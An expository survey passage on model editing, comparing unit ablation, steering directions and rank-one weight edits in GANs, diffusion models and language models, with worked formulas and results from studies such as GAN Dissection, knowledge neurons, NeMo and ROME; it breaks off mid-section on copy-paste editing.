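# Editing units, directions and weights in image generators and language models

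## Image generators, language models and what counts as a clean edit

Model editing changes what a trained image or text generator produces by intervening in its internal workings, without retraining it from scratch. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) took a network that generates pictures of churches, identified a small set of internal components that drive the drawing of trees, and set them to zero. As they switched off more of these components, the trees thinned out but the buildings stayed. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered a single weight matrix in the language model GPT-2 XL to change one fact, making the physicist Pierre Curie a physician. The edited model then wrote a sentence crediting him with the first vaccine. In a human evaluation of 50 such edits, however, readers tended to find the text less fluent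 than text from a competing editing method.

Edits to image generators have a reputation for being cleaner than edits to language models. Anyone looking at the church pictures can see that the trees are gone and the roof has not moved, whereas changing a fact in a language model may affect sentences that nobody has tested. But this reputation comes from separate literatures that use separate tests, so the measurements need to be compared to see whether it holds up.

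### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed. Its input is a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers usually drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, 2020). The generator passes this vector through a stack of layers. In a convolutional GAN, each layer outputs a feature map, which is a small grid of positions with many channels. The layer that Bau and colleagues studied most has 512 channels. If $h$ stands for the layers up to some point and $f$ for the rest, the image is $x = f(h(z))$. An experimenter can stop after $h$, change the intermediate result $r = h(z)$, and then run $f$ to produce the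 edited image. Generation takes one pass, and the classic models have no text prompt.

A diffusion model starts from Gaussian noise and removes noise over several steps until an image remains, as *Concept Lancet* (2025) describes. At step $t$, the network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it, and the sampler subtracts part of that prediction before the next step. Stable Diffusion, the most heavily studied open model, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result to pixels at the end. The number of steps varies, and *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) used generators that need only four.

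In Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL, the denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and expands it again, with shortcuts between matching resolutions. Newer generators such as FLUX use a transformer instead. In both designs, a text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). A U-Net takes in these vectors through cross-attention layers, where each image position assigns a weight to every prompt token and receives the weighted mix. Transformer generators often run text and image through parallel streams that exchange information inside each block. The text encoder is a separate target for editing, and it is close to being a language model itself. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) points out that Stable Diffusion's text encoder has the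 same general architecture as GPT, although it was not trained to predict the next word.

Most text-to-image models also rely on classifier-free guidance, one of several forms of guidance that *SHIFT* (2026) lists. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

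With $w = 1$ this is the prompted prediction. Larger values push the picture harder towards the prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues observe that low values in SDXL tend to strip out the content of the image, so a user cannot turn $w$ down to make a sketch style slightly weaker. The value of $w$ can also change how strong an edit looks. If an edit changes only the prompted prediction, guidance multiplies that change by $w$; if it changes both predictions by the same amount, guidance leaves the change as it is.

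An autoregressive transformer, the usual kind of language model, produces text one token at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, and every layer adds two contributions to that vector. In the notation of Meng and colleagues,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term $a$ brings in information from that token and earlier ones, never from later ones. The term $m$ comes from an MLP, a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An edit that changes one token thus changes the input for every token after it. A GAN has no such loop. A diffusion model has a loop of another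 sort, since the whole image goes back in at every step and later steps can still revise what earlier ones drew.

### Where an edit acts and how long it lasts

Editors intervene on units, directions or weights. A unit is one channel of a convolutional feature map or one neuron in a transformer's MLP layer, and the edit sets it to zero or another chosen value. A direction is a vector $v$ in one of the model's internal spaces, and the edit replaces a state $r$ with $r + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021) describes a GAN trained on bedrooms in which moving the latent vector along one direction makes indoor lighting appear. In language models, editors add a steering vector to the activations while the model generates text. A single unit is the simplest kind of direction, one that lies along a single axis of the activation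 space. A weight edit replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$ instead of changing the activations directly.

These choices usually affect how long an edit lasts. A change to units or activations lasts only while someone applies it, so it can affect a single output, whereas a weight edit affects every later output. The distinction is not sharp, however. Bau and colleagues chose their tree units once for the whole class of trees rather than for each picture, so they could leave the same units off for every church the network generated. Rodríguez and colleagues' steering method rescales and shifts each activation. Because that operation is linear, they can turn it into a weight edit by folding it into a neighbouring weight matrix, which adds no computation when the model runs.

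Editing a model's internals differs from ordinary photo editing by instruction, where a user gives a trained system a picture and a request. InstructPix2Pix works that way, and so does *EditAR* (2025), which outputs the edited picture as a sequence of tokens. Such a system is doing what it was trained to do, and it can produce a good result without anyone knowing where in the network an attribute is represented. *CASL* (2026), which steers a diffusion model through sparse internal features, makes the same distinction and presents its steering component as a causal probe of the model rather than an image editor. Good results from a photo editor are therefore not evidence that the internals of image generators are easy to edit.

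### Five measures of a clean edit

An edit can be clean by one measure and fail badly by another, so five measures need separate scores. When Meng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to insert false facts into the language model GPT-J, every edit took effect, but the model then got nearly 90% of the test questions about neighbouring subjects wrong.

Efficacy is how often the edit produces the requested change on the prompt or image it was made for. For a fact with true answer $o^c$ and new answer $o^*$, Meng and colleagues count a success whenever $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ after the edit. This test is lenient because the new answer need not be the model's top choice. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, use a stricter test that requires the most likely next token to match the first token of the new answer. For images, researchers normally measure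 efficacy with another network. Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, which labels each pixel, to compare an object's area before and after the edit. Rodríguez and colleagues used an image classifier to test whether a picture fitted "a picture of" some style better than "a picture of something".

Generalisation is how often the change also appears when the prompt is reworded, or in new images where it should appear. Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset has 21,919 records, with about two paraphrases for each edit. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) applies the same idea to text-to-image models and scores edits on efficacy, generality and specificity.

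Specificity is how far outputs that should not change stay the same, and the measured result depends heavily on which outputs are tested. The older zsRE benchmark draws its unrelated questions from a huge pool of possible facts, and fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered the score there only from 24.2 to 23.2. CounterFact instead asks about close neighbours that share the original answer, such as other physicists when the edit concerns Curie, and there fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.1 to 40.4. The edit would have seemed harmless on zsRE alone. Image edits can also change unrelated outputs. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applied a plain steering vector for blurriness to a one-step image generator, pictures unrelated to the target concepts changed as much as related ones. Both kinds of test still require someone to guess which outputs an edit might damage. *Automatically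 Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tries to address this by searching for differences between the original and altered models across banks of prompts.

Retained output quality means that the edited model still produces good pictures or prose, whatever the subject. For text, Meng and colleagues measure how varied the word sequences are, because a damaged model often repeats itself. One rival method turned Curie's biography into repetitions of the word "medicine". *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tests edited models on general knowledge and arithmetic. For images, a common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Severe damage is visible without a score. *Implicit Priors Editing* reports that repeated edits with an earlier method, TIME, reduced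 Stable Diffusion's output to salt-and-pepper noise.

An edit is persistent if it survives later attempts to bring the old behaviour back, for instance with prompts designed to evade the edit. Persistence matters most when the aim is to remove something permanently. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark for removing concepts from text-to-image models, includes resistance to such attacks among its nine metrics. It also points out that researchers have so far tested methods on different datasets, with different metrics and settings, which is a reason for caution about any ranking of them.

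### Entanglement

Many failures of specificity come from entanglement. Two attributes are entangled when changing one also changes the other, because the model represents them in overlapping ways. Suppose the strength of attribute B depends roughly linearly on the latent vector $z$, as $s_B(z) = w_B \cdot z + b$. Adding $\alpha v$ to $z$, where $v$ is the edit direction, changes B by $\alpha\,(w_B \cdot v)$, so B stays fixed only if $v$ is perpendicular to $w_B$. If older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs, a direction for age may well have a component along the direction for glasses. Real generators are only approximately linear, so a large enough step can change other attributes even when the directions are perpendicular.

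How entangled a model looks depends on the layer. In a GAN that generates images of living rooms, Bau and colleagues found almost no units matching recognisable objects in the first convolutional layer and many in the middle layers. The claim that GANs are disentangled is therefore too vague unless the layer is specified.

The forum post *turning off lights with model editing* retells a small example from talks by David Bau. The post first describes asking the image generator DALL-E 2 for a bedroom with unlit lamps. In three attempts, the one borderline success made the whole room dark. Bau's group, working inside a GAN trained on bedrooms, found one neuron that set the brightness of the lamps. In pictures with two lamps, it changed both together, and the researchers could not find a neuron for only one of them. The neuron also changed too little, because the glow on the wall stayed when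 the lamp went out. About 20 other neurons controlled subtler lighting effects of that kind.

Some changes that accompany an edit are wanted. Turning off a lamp in an image should darken the wall behind it, and if an edit makes Curie a physician, his colleagues may plausibly become physicians too. But two of the rival editing methods in Meng and colleagues' comparison also made the model place Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, in medicine, which the edit did not call for. Whoever writes a specificity test has to decide beforehand which changes follow from the edit and which are damage, even when the output is a picture.

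### Published comparisons

A limited search found no published experiment that makes equivalent edits to an image generator and a language model and scores both on the same measures. The impression does appear in a comment under the post about the lamps, where the commenter treats it as known that GANs have disentangled latent variables and adds, "man I wish this was true of LLMs". The remark is about GANs, not diffusion models. The same commenter prefers changing a single latent variable to the factual edits of Meng and colleagues, partly because those edits need optimisation to find the change. This reason concerns how simple the intervention is, and a simple intervention can still have unintended effects.

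*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* describes model editing as less developed in multimodal models, including text-to-image generators, than in language models. This does not contradict the commenter, because a field can have fewer editing methods and still have cleaner ones.

Rodríguez and colleagues come closer to a comparison because they apply one steering method to both kinds of model. On the language model Gemma2-2B, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. On SDXL, it raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to about 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. Both edits appear successful with modest side effects, but nobody can say whether losing 1.8 points on a knowledge test is worse than losing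 a fifth of an image-text similarity score. The researchers acknowledge that a diffusion model's usefulness is harder to assess.

The largest gap between text and images in this literature favours text. Gao and colleagues edited facts in models that generate both, then checked whether the change appeared in each kind of output. In one model, BLIP3o-4B, an editing method called PMET succeeded on 76.3% of the text tests, but only 18.5% of the generated images showed the new fact. The experiment measures how well an edit carries over from text to images, because the edit was made in the text side of the model and had to reach the image generator indirectly. The text test also required only one correct token, while the image test required a visible, recognisable object. The gap therefore doesn't show that images are harder to edit, and an edit made directly in the image generator might do much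 better.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares factual edits in ordinary language models with the same kind of edits in models that start from masked positions and fill them in over several steps. Because both produce text, the comparison can help separate the effect of the generation process from the effect of the medium, but it cannot show how pictures compare with prose.

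## Switching individual units on and off

If each unit in an image generator represented one recognisable thing, we could remove trees from a picture by turning off the tree unit. Bau and colleagues tested how close generators come to this, using Progressive GANs that each learn a single type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. They first looked for units whose activity coincides with an object in the picture, then checked whether those units cause the object to appear.

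### Matching units to objects

A unit's activation map is coarser than the image, so the researchers enlarge it to the image's size. They then mark every position where the unit's value exceeds a chosen threshold, which gives a mask of where the unit is strongly active. A segmentation network marks which pixels of the same image belong to each of 336 object classes, such as table or sofa. If the unit's mask consistently overlaps the table pixels across many images, the unit is a candidate table unit.

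The score for this match is the intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area where both masks are on divided by the area where at least one is:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, $s_c(x)$ is the mask for class $c$ in image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over random latent vectors. A score of 1 means the masks match exactly. The researchers use a separate set of images to choose the threshold $t_{u,c}$ that makes the unit's mask most informative about the object's mask, as measured by their mutual information divided by their joint entropy.

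In one of the better matches, a unit in a dining-room generator reached an IoU of 0.34 for tables, even though the tables varied in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. A unit needed an IoU of only 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75 to count as matching a class. Many units also matched the same kind of object. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

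Bau and colleagues also asked people to describe all 512 units in one layer of a living-room image generator, based on the images that activated each unit most. For 201 units, at least half of the labels shared the same word. The other 311 fell short of that threshold, so most units in the layer had no obvious name, even though the generator made only living-room images.

### Testing whether the units cause the object

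A unit can overlap with an object without causing it. To test for causation, the researchers force a set of units $U$ off by setting them to zero, which they call ablation, or force them on by setting them to a constant $k$, roughly their average value at places where the object is present. They compare the two resulting images using the average causal effect:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

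The units at positions $P$ are on in image $x_i$ and off in image $x_a$. The effect is large if the object appears in $x_i$ but disappears from $x_a$. Dividing the effect by how often the class normally appears makes rare and common objects comparable.

Because most objects depend on several units, the researchers need to find the best set. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. Instead they give each unit a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's value $r_u$ by $1-\alpha_u$, and partial insertion replaces it with $\alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u) r_u$. They then look for the dial settings

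$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\,\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises high settings, which favours a small set of units. The search starts by setting each dial in proportion to its unit's IoU, then improves the settings by gradient descent. Half of the positions it samples contain the object, and half would contain it if every unit were on. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the highest settings.

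This objective measures only the target object, so the search doesn't favor units that affect that object alone. A set of units that removed both trees and lamp posts would score as well as one that removed only trees. The segmentation network also guides the search and scores the result, so its mistakes can affect both. In an older bedroom GAN that produced more distorted pictures, the network detected sky and ground in indoor scenes. Bau and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out units that tended to be active in unrealistic images.

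### Removing artefacts and objects

For the best-measured result, people picked the units by eye, without the search. They looked at the ten images, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated each of the 512 units most, and flagged 20 units whose images repeatedly showed visible defects. This took about ten minutes. Setting those 20 units to zero improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for images made with the random units zeroed.

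The researchers computed the distance on 10,000 images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the average picture probably improved less than these defect-prone ones. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk on the same work, gives different figures, with the distance falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and raters preferring the repaired images 79.0% of the time. The pattern is the same, and switching off random units again made almost no difference. The random control also suggests that the layer has some spare capacity, since switching off 4% of its units at random did no measurable harm.

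Some objects were easier to remove than others. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object erased most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows, while tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The difficulty also depended on the type of scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes they shrank or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings.

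Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how optional the generator has learned that object to be. Curtains are optional in a conference room, but chairs are part of what makes it a conference room. Building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the images used to train a bedroom generator rarely show a bedroom without them. This is a hypothesis, and the fixed limit of 20 units could also explain the difficulty. If chairs depend on 60 units, switching off 20 would reduce the number of chairs without removing them all, even if chairs were optional.

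Whether the researchers could add an object depended on the location. They forced 20 door units on at a single position in church scenes. On a building, a door appeared with a size, orientation and material that suited the wall, and this worked especially well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. The researchers traced the change through the network and found that the same intervention in the fourth layer affected the final layers more near a building than near trees or sky. Later layers were evidently suppressing doors in implausible places, but the researchers list how this happens as an open question.

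The later layers fitted each door to its surroundings, which made the successful doors look natural but also made the edit fail wherever a door would look odd. Judging whether the edit is clean means considering both the successes and the failures. An editor who saw only doors on buildings would overestimate how much control the door units give.

### Knowledge neurons

The closest counterpart in language models is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), a study of BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks in a sentence. BERT's 12 MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each, 36,864 in total. Each neuron has its own output vector, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how active its neuron is. The researchers looked for the neurons that BERT relies on to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

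They gave each neuron $w_i$ an attribution score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. The formula raises the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the answer. If every other neuron stays as it was, the integral works out to $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, the probability that the model would lose if that one neuron were off. The score is therefore the language-model version of an ablation test, applied to one neuron at a time. In practice the researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps.

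For each fact, the researchers selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred across most rewordings of the sentence. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, partly because the researchers adjusted the recurrence requirement until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09.

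Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. Neurons that the researchers picked only for being highly active had almost no effect in either test. The percentages are relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.6 would drop to about 0.43 and could easily still be the model's first choice.

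Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing weights, namely the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added the new answer's, multiplied by eight. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases but became the requested answer in only 34.4%. With random neurons the figures were 4.7% and zero, so the selected neurons plainly matter.

Erasing a whole relation is closer to removing trees from images of churches, because it targets a category of content with one fixed set of units. For each of four relations, the researchers set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the correct words. Erasing place of birth raised perplexity by 106.6% on questions about that relation and by 1.1% on questions about other relations. For work location, the increases were 141.2%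 and 10.1%. The edits were fairly specific, but they didn't remove the relations, since a doubling of perplexity means that the model gives the right answer about half its earlier probability on average.

The intervention in BERT, which had weaker effects, was also much smaller. Twenty units are 4% of the GAN layer but about 0.05% of BERT's MLP neurons. This comparison is rough, because a GAN unit covers every position in the image and the GAN has other layers. More recent language models have many more neurons than BERT. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, which is small by current standards.

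Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They looked for neurons that help BERT choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that the search had never used, such as "both" and "several". It lowered the probability of "scattered" too, a word that appears more often with plurals but is also grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The researchers conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than grammatical number.

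Niu and colleagues also found that changes in probability seldom changed the model's answer. Switching off the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of its choices. For facts, they cite another group's tests, in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, that these patterns aren't knowledge, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the network.

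Whether a pattern counts as knowledge matters little for editing, since researchers can switch off a GAN's tree units without settling the question. The low success rates are the more serious objection, because they show that researchers can find neurons that influence an answer and still be unable to control it.

### Superposition

A neuron may also affect several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to analyse completely.

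They start from the idea that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the activation is $\sum_i x_i W_i$. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features than it has neurons, but then one active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely active at once.

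In one toy model, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged like the points of a pentagon.

In this arrangement, switching off a neuron to remove one feature can badly damage two others. Suppose one of the five directions lies along the first neuron's axis. Setting that neuron to zero removes the feature completely, but the other four directions also have a component along that axis. If the next layer measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, a feature at angle $\theta$ from the axis keeps $\sin^2\theta$ of its strength. The two nearest features, at 72°, keep about 90%, and the two at 144° keep only about 35%.

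Sparsity also makes such damage easy to miss, because the damage appears only on the rare inputs where the affected features are active. A language model could pass a test on a few hundred sentences after the edit and still mishandle some uncommon topic as a result of it. A generator that makes only images of churches has fewer topics where damage could go unnoticed, which is one reason to suspect that its narrow training data made the GAN edits look cleaner.

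Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons have one clear meaning, such as curve detectors in the early layers of an image classifier, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They don't attribute this difference to the networks' basic design. Convolutional layers and transformer MLPs both apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, but superposition counteracts this tendency.

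More recent evidence on language-model neurons is more favourable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could explain a model's behaviour with as few MLP neurons as components from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train specifically to find separate features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject on a standard test. When the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering these neurons could change the answer.

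*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also supports this. A transcoder is a network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer using features that are mostly inactive, on the assumption that the original neurons are too muddled to interpret. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, many learned features closely matched a single existing neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for over half of all feature activity. Transcoders were still better at recovering fine-grained concepts.

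These results weaken the claim that language-model neurons are useless for editing, but they don't contradict superposition, because a small group of neurons can control verb agreement on a test and still serve other functions in other sentences. The 2026 papers provide stronger evidence that the edits have their intended effect than that they leave other behavior unchanged. The papers also suggest that four neurons, the number Dai and colleagues used, may often be too few.

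### Memorised images in diffusion models

Diffusion models are a test of whether image generators avoid these problems. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training pictures almost exactly when given the right caption. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible in the value layers of cross-attention, which compute the information each word passes to the picture.

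Their search begins with the observation that a memorised caption activates some neurons unusually strongly. For each neuron they compute

$$z_i(y) = \frac{a_i(y) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $a_i(y)$ is the neuron's activation for caption $y$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on ordinary captions. They switch off the most extreme neurons, lowering the bar until the model stops converging on the same picture from different starting noise. They measure this convergence after a single denoising step, which keeps the search fast. Then they turn the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keep off only those whose return brings the memorised picture back.

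For captions that produced an exact copy, the search ended with a median of four neurons, and in 28 cases with only one. Switching these neurons off reduced the similarity between the output and the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while the image still matched its caption about as well as before. Switching off random neurons in the same layers left the similarity at 0.80. Switching off up to 750 of the neurons found by the search did not noticeably harm other images. Captions that reproduced only a layout or part of a picture involved more neurons, with a median of 21, and about a third of them involved 50 or more.

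On these measures, the edit is cleaner than anything Dai and colleagues achieved with facts. But two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, were involved in 17% of the exact copies, so a neuron doesn't always correspond to a single picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues warn that the neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the network carry out.

*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), by a second group, describes a method that removes individual weights instead of whole neurons. The method worked about equally well whichever set of memorised images was used to choose the weights. The group took this as a sign that memorisation sits in one compact part of the model, a conclusion similar to the first group's.

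Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, including several of the original NeMo researchers, tested both methods in *Finding Dori* (2025). They tried to bring each memorised picture back by adjusting the numerical text embedding that the image network receives, instead of typing a caption. Captions reproduced 98% of the memorised pictures before any edit and 20% after the NeMo edit, but adjusted embeddings brought back 99% after that edit. After the weight-removal method, captions reproduced none of the pictures, but adjusted embeddings brought back 72%. As a control, the researchers tried the same technique on pictures that the model had not memorised. It almost never worked, so the technique was recovering images that the edited model still contained.

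They then examined whether a memorised picture is stored in a specific place. Embeddings scattered across the whole space could produce the same picture, and they activated the network about as differently from one another as captions for different pictures did. The two editing methods also identified different layers as important, and each chose different weights depending on which embedding it started from. The four neurons that NeMo finds for a caption seem to be involved in only one of the ways the network can produce the picture, so switching them off leaves the others available.

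The NeMo edit still works most of the time when someone types ordinary captions. But it doesn't remove pictures permanently, which matters when a developer releases the weights and wants a private or copyrighted picture to be gone. With the second method, removing ten times as many weights did get rid of the pictures, but it seriously damaged the model's other images. Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they retrained all the model's weights against the attack instead of changing only selected weights. Only 2% of the pictures then came back, and general image quality didn't suffer.

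This finding concerns individual pictures, so a whole category such as trees may not be equally scattered. Researchers are still developing neuron-level methods, such as *OrthoEraser* (2026), for removing broad concepts from diffusion models. But Bau and colleagues never searched for inputs that would bring the trees back after ablation, so we can't tell from their church pictures whether the GAN had lost the ability to draw trees or only its usual way of drawing them.

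## Rewriting one association in a layer's weights

Switching off units removes what they help to draw, but it can't make a generator draw a spire wherever it would have drawn a dome. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) made this kind of replacement by changing one layer's weights in a few chosen directions, sometimes only one. Two years later, a group that again included David Bau used the same algebra to change facts in GPT-2 XL. The shared algebra allows an unusually direct comparison between an image edit and a text edit.

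### A layer as a memory

The method treats a layer as a memory that returns a stored vector, the value $v$, when it receives a matching vector, the key $k$. In a purely linear layer with weight matrix $W$, $v = Wk$.

In a convolutional layer, a key is the list of channel values at one position of the feature map. Bau and colleagues give the example of a layer that takes in 512 channels and returns 256 through a 3 × 3 kernel. Each key then has 512 numbers, and each value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 numbers, which describe a small patch of the next feature map. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so changing the value for one key can change tower tops across the generator's pictures.

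If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ would return every value exactly. An $N$-dimensional space has room for only $N$ such keys, however. With more keys than that, the best a matrix can do in general is keep the total squared error small:

$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2$$

If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values, setting the derivative to zero gives $W_0 KK^\top = VK^\top$. The method assumes that training has left the layer's weights at this minimum.

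Now suppose that an editor wants the key $k_*$ to return a new value $v_*$. The new weights $W_1$ must satisfy $W_1 k_* = v_*$ exactly. Among all the matrices that do, the method picks the one with the smallest total error on the old associations. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and the constraint adds one term to the earlier equation:

$$W_1 KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

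The vector $\Lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how far the constraint forces the weights away from the old minimum. Replacing $VK^\top$ with $W_0KK^\top$, writing $C = KK^\top$ and multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$ gives the update:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one update. Its direction in the space of keys, $C^{-1}k_*$, doesn't depend on the new value at all. The new value affects only $\Lambda$, which follows from multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and applying the constraint:

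$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now.

### What the matrix C does

The matrix $C$ summarises which keys the layer receives often. After the edit, the output for any other key $k$ shifts by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the update along directions that are common among the stored keys and enlarges it along rare ones.

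Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and let $W_0 = (1, 0)$. It has stored five associations, four with the key $(1,0)$ and one with the key $(0,1)$, so $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The editor wants the key $k_* = (1,1)$ to return 2.25. At present it returns 1, which leaves a gap of 1.25. The update direction is $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is also 1.25, so $\Lambda = 1$ and

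$$W_1 = (1, 0) + (0.25, 1) = (1.25, 1)$$

The new key returns 2.25, as required, and the output for the frequent key $(1,0)$ rises from 1 to 1.25. If the editor ignores $C$ and updates along $k_*$ itself, the weights become $(1.625, 0.625)$. The new key still returns 2.25, but the output for the frequent key rises by 0.625 instead of 0.25.

The output for the rare key $(0,1)$ shifts more with $C$, by 1 instead of 0.625. The total squared error over the five stored associations is still lower with $C$, at 1.25 against about 1.95, because the frequent key counts four times. Using $C$ better preserves what the layer does most often, but it moves some of the damage to unusual inputs, where tests are least likely to find it.

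Real GAN layers also contain biases, normalisation and other nonlinear steps, so no formula gives $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d = C^{-1}k_*$ and use gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^\top) \rVert$$

where $f$ is the whole layer, including its nonlinear steps. In their main version, they let all the layer's weights move freely and project the change back onto the allowed direction every ten steps. This disturbed the rest of the picture less than optimising $\Lambda$ directly. If the new object covers several positions, the edit involves several keys, and the update may need more than one direction.

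### Copy, paste and context

The program derives these vectors from a user's copy and paste. The user brushes over an object in a generated picture, such as a rider's helmet, and pastes it into another picture, on a horse's head. The program uses the helmet's features in the layer's output as the target value and the features entering the layer at the horse's head as the key.

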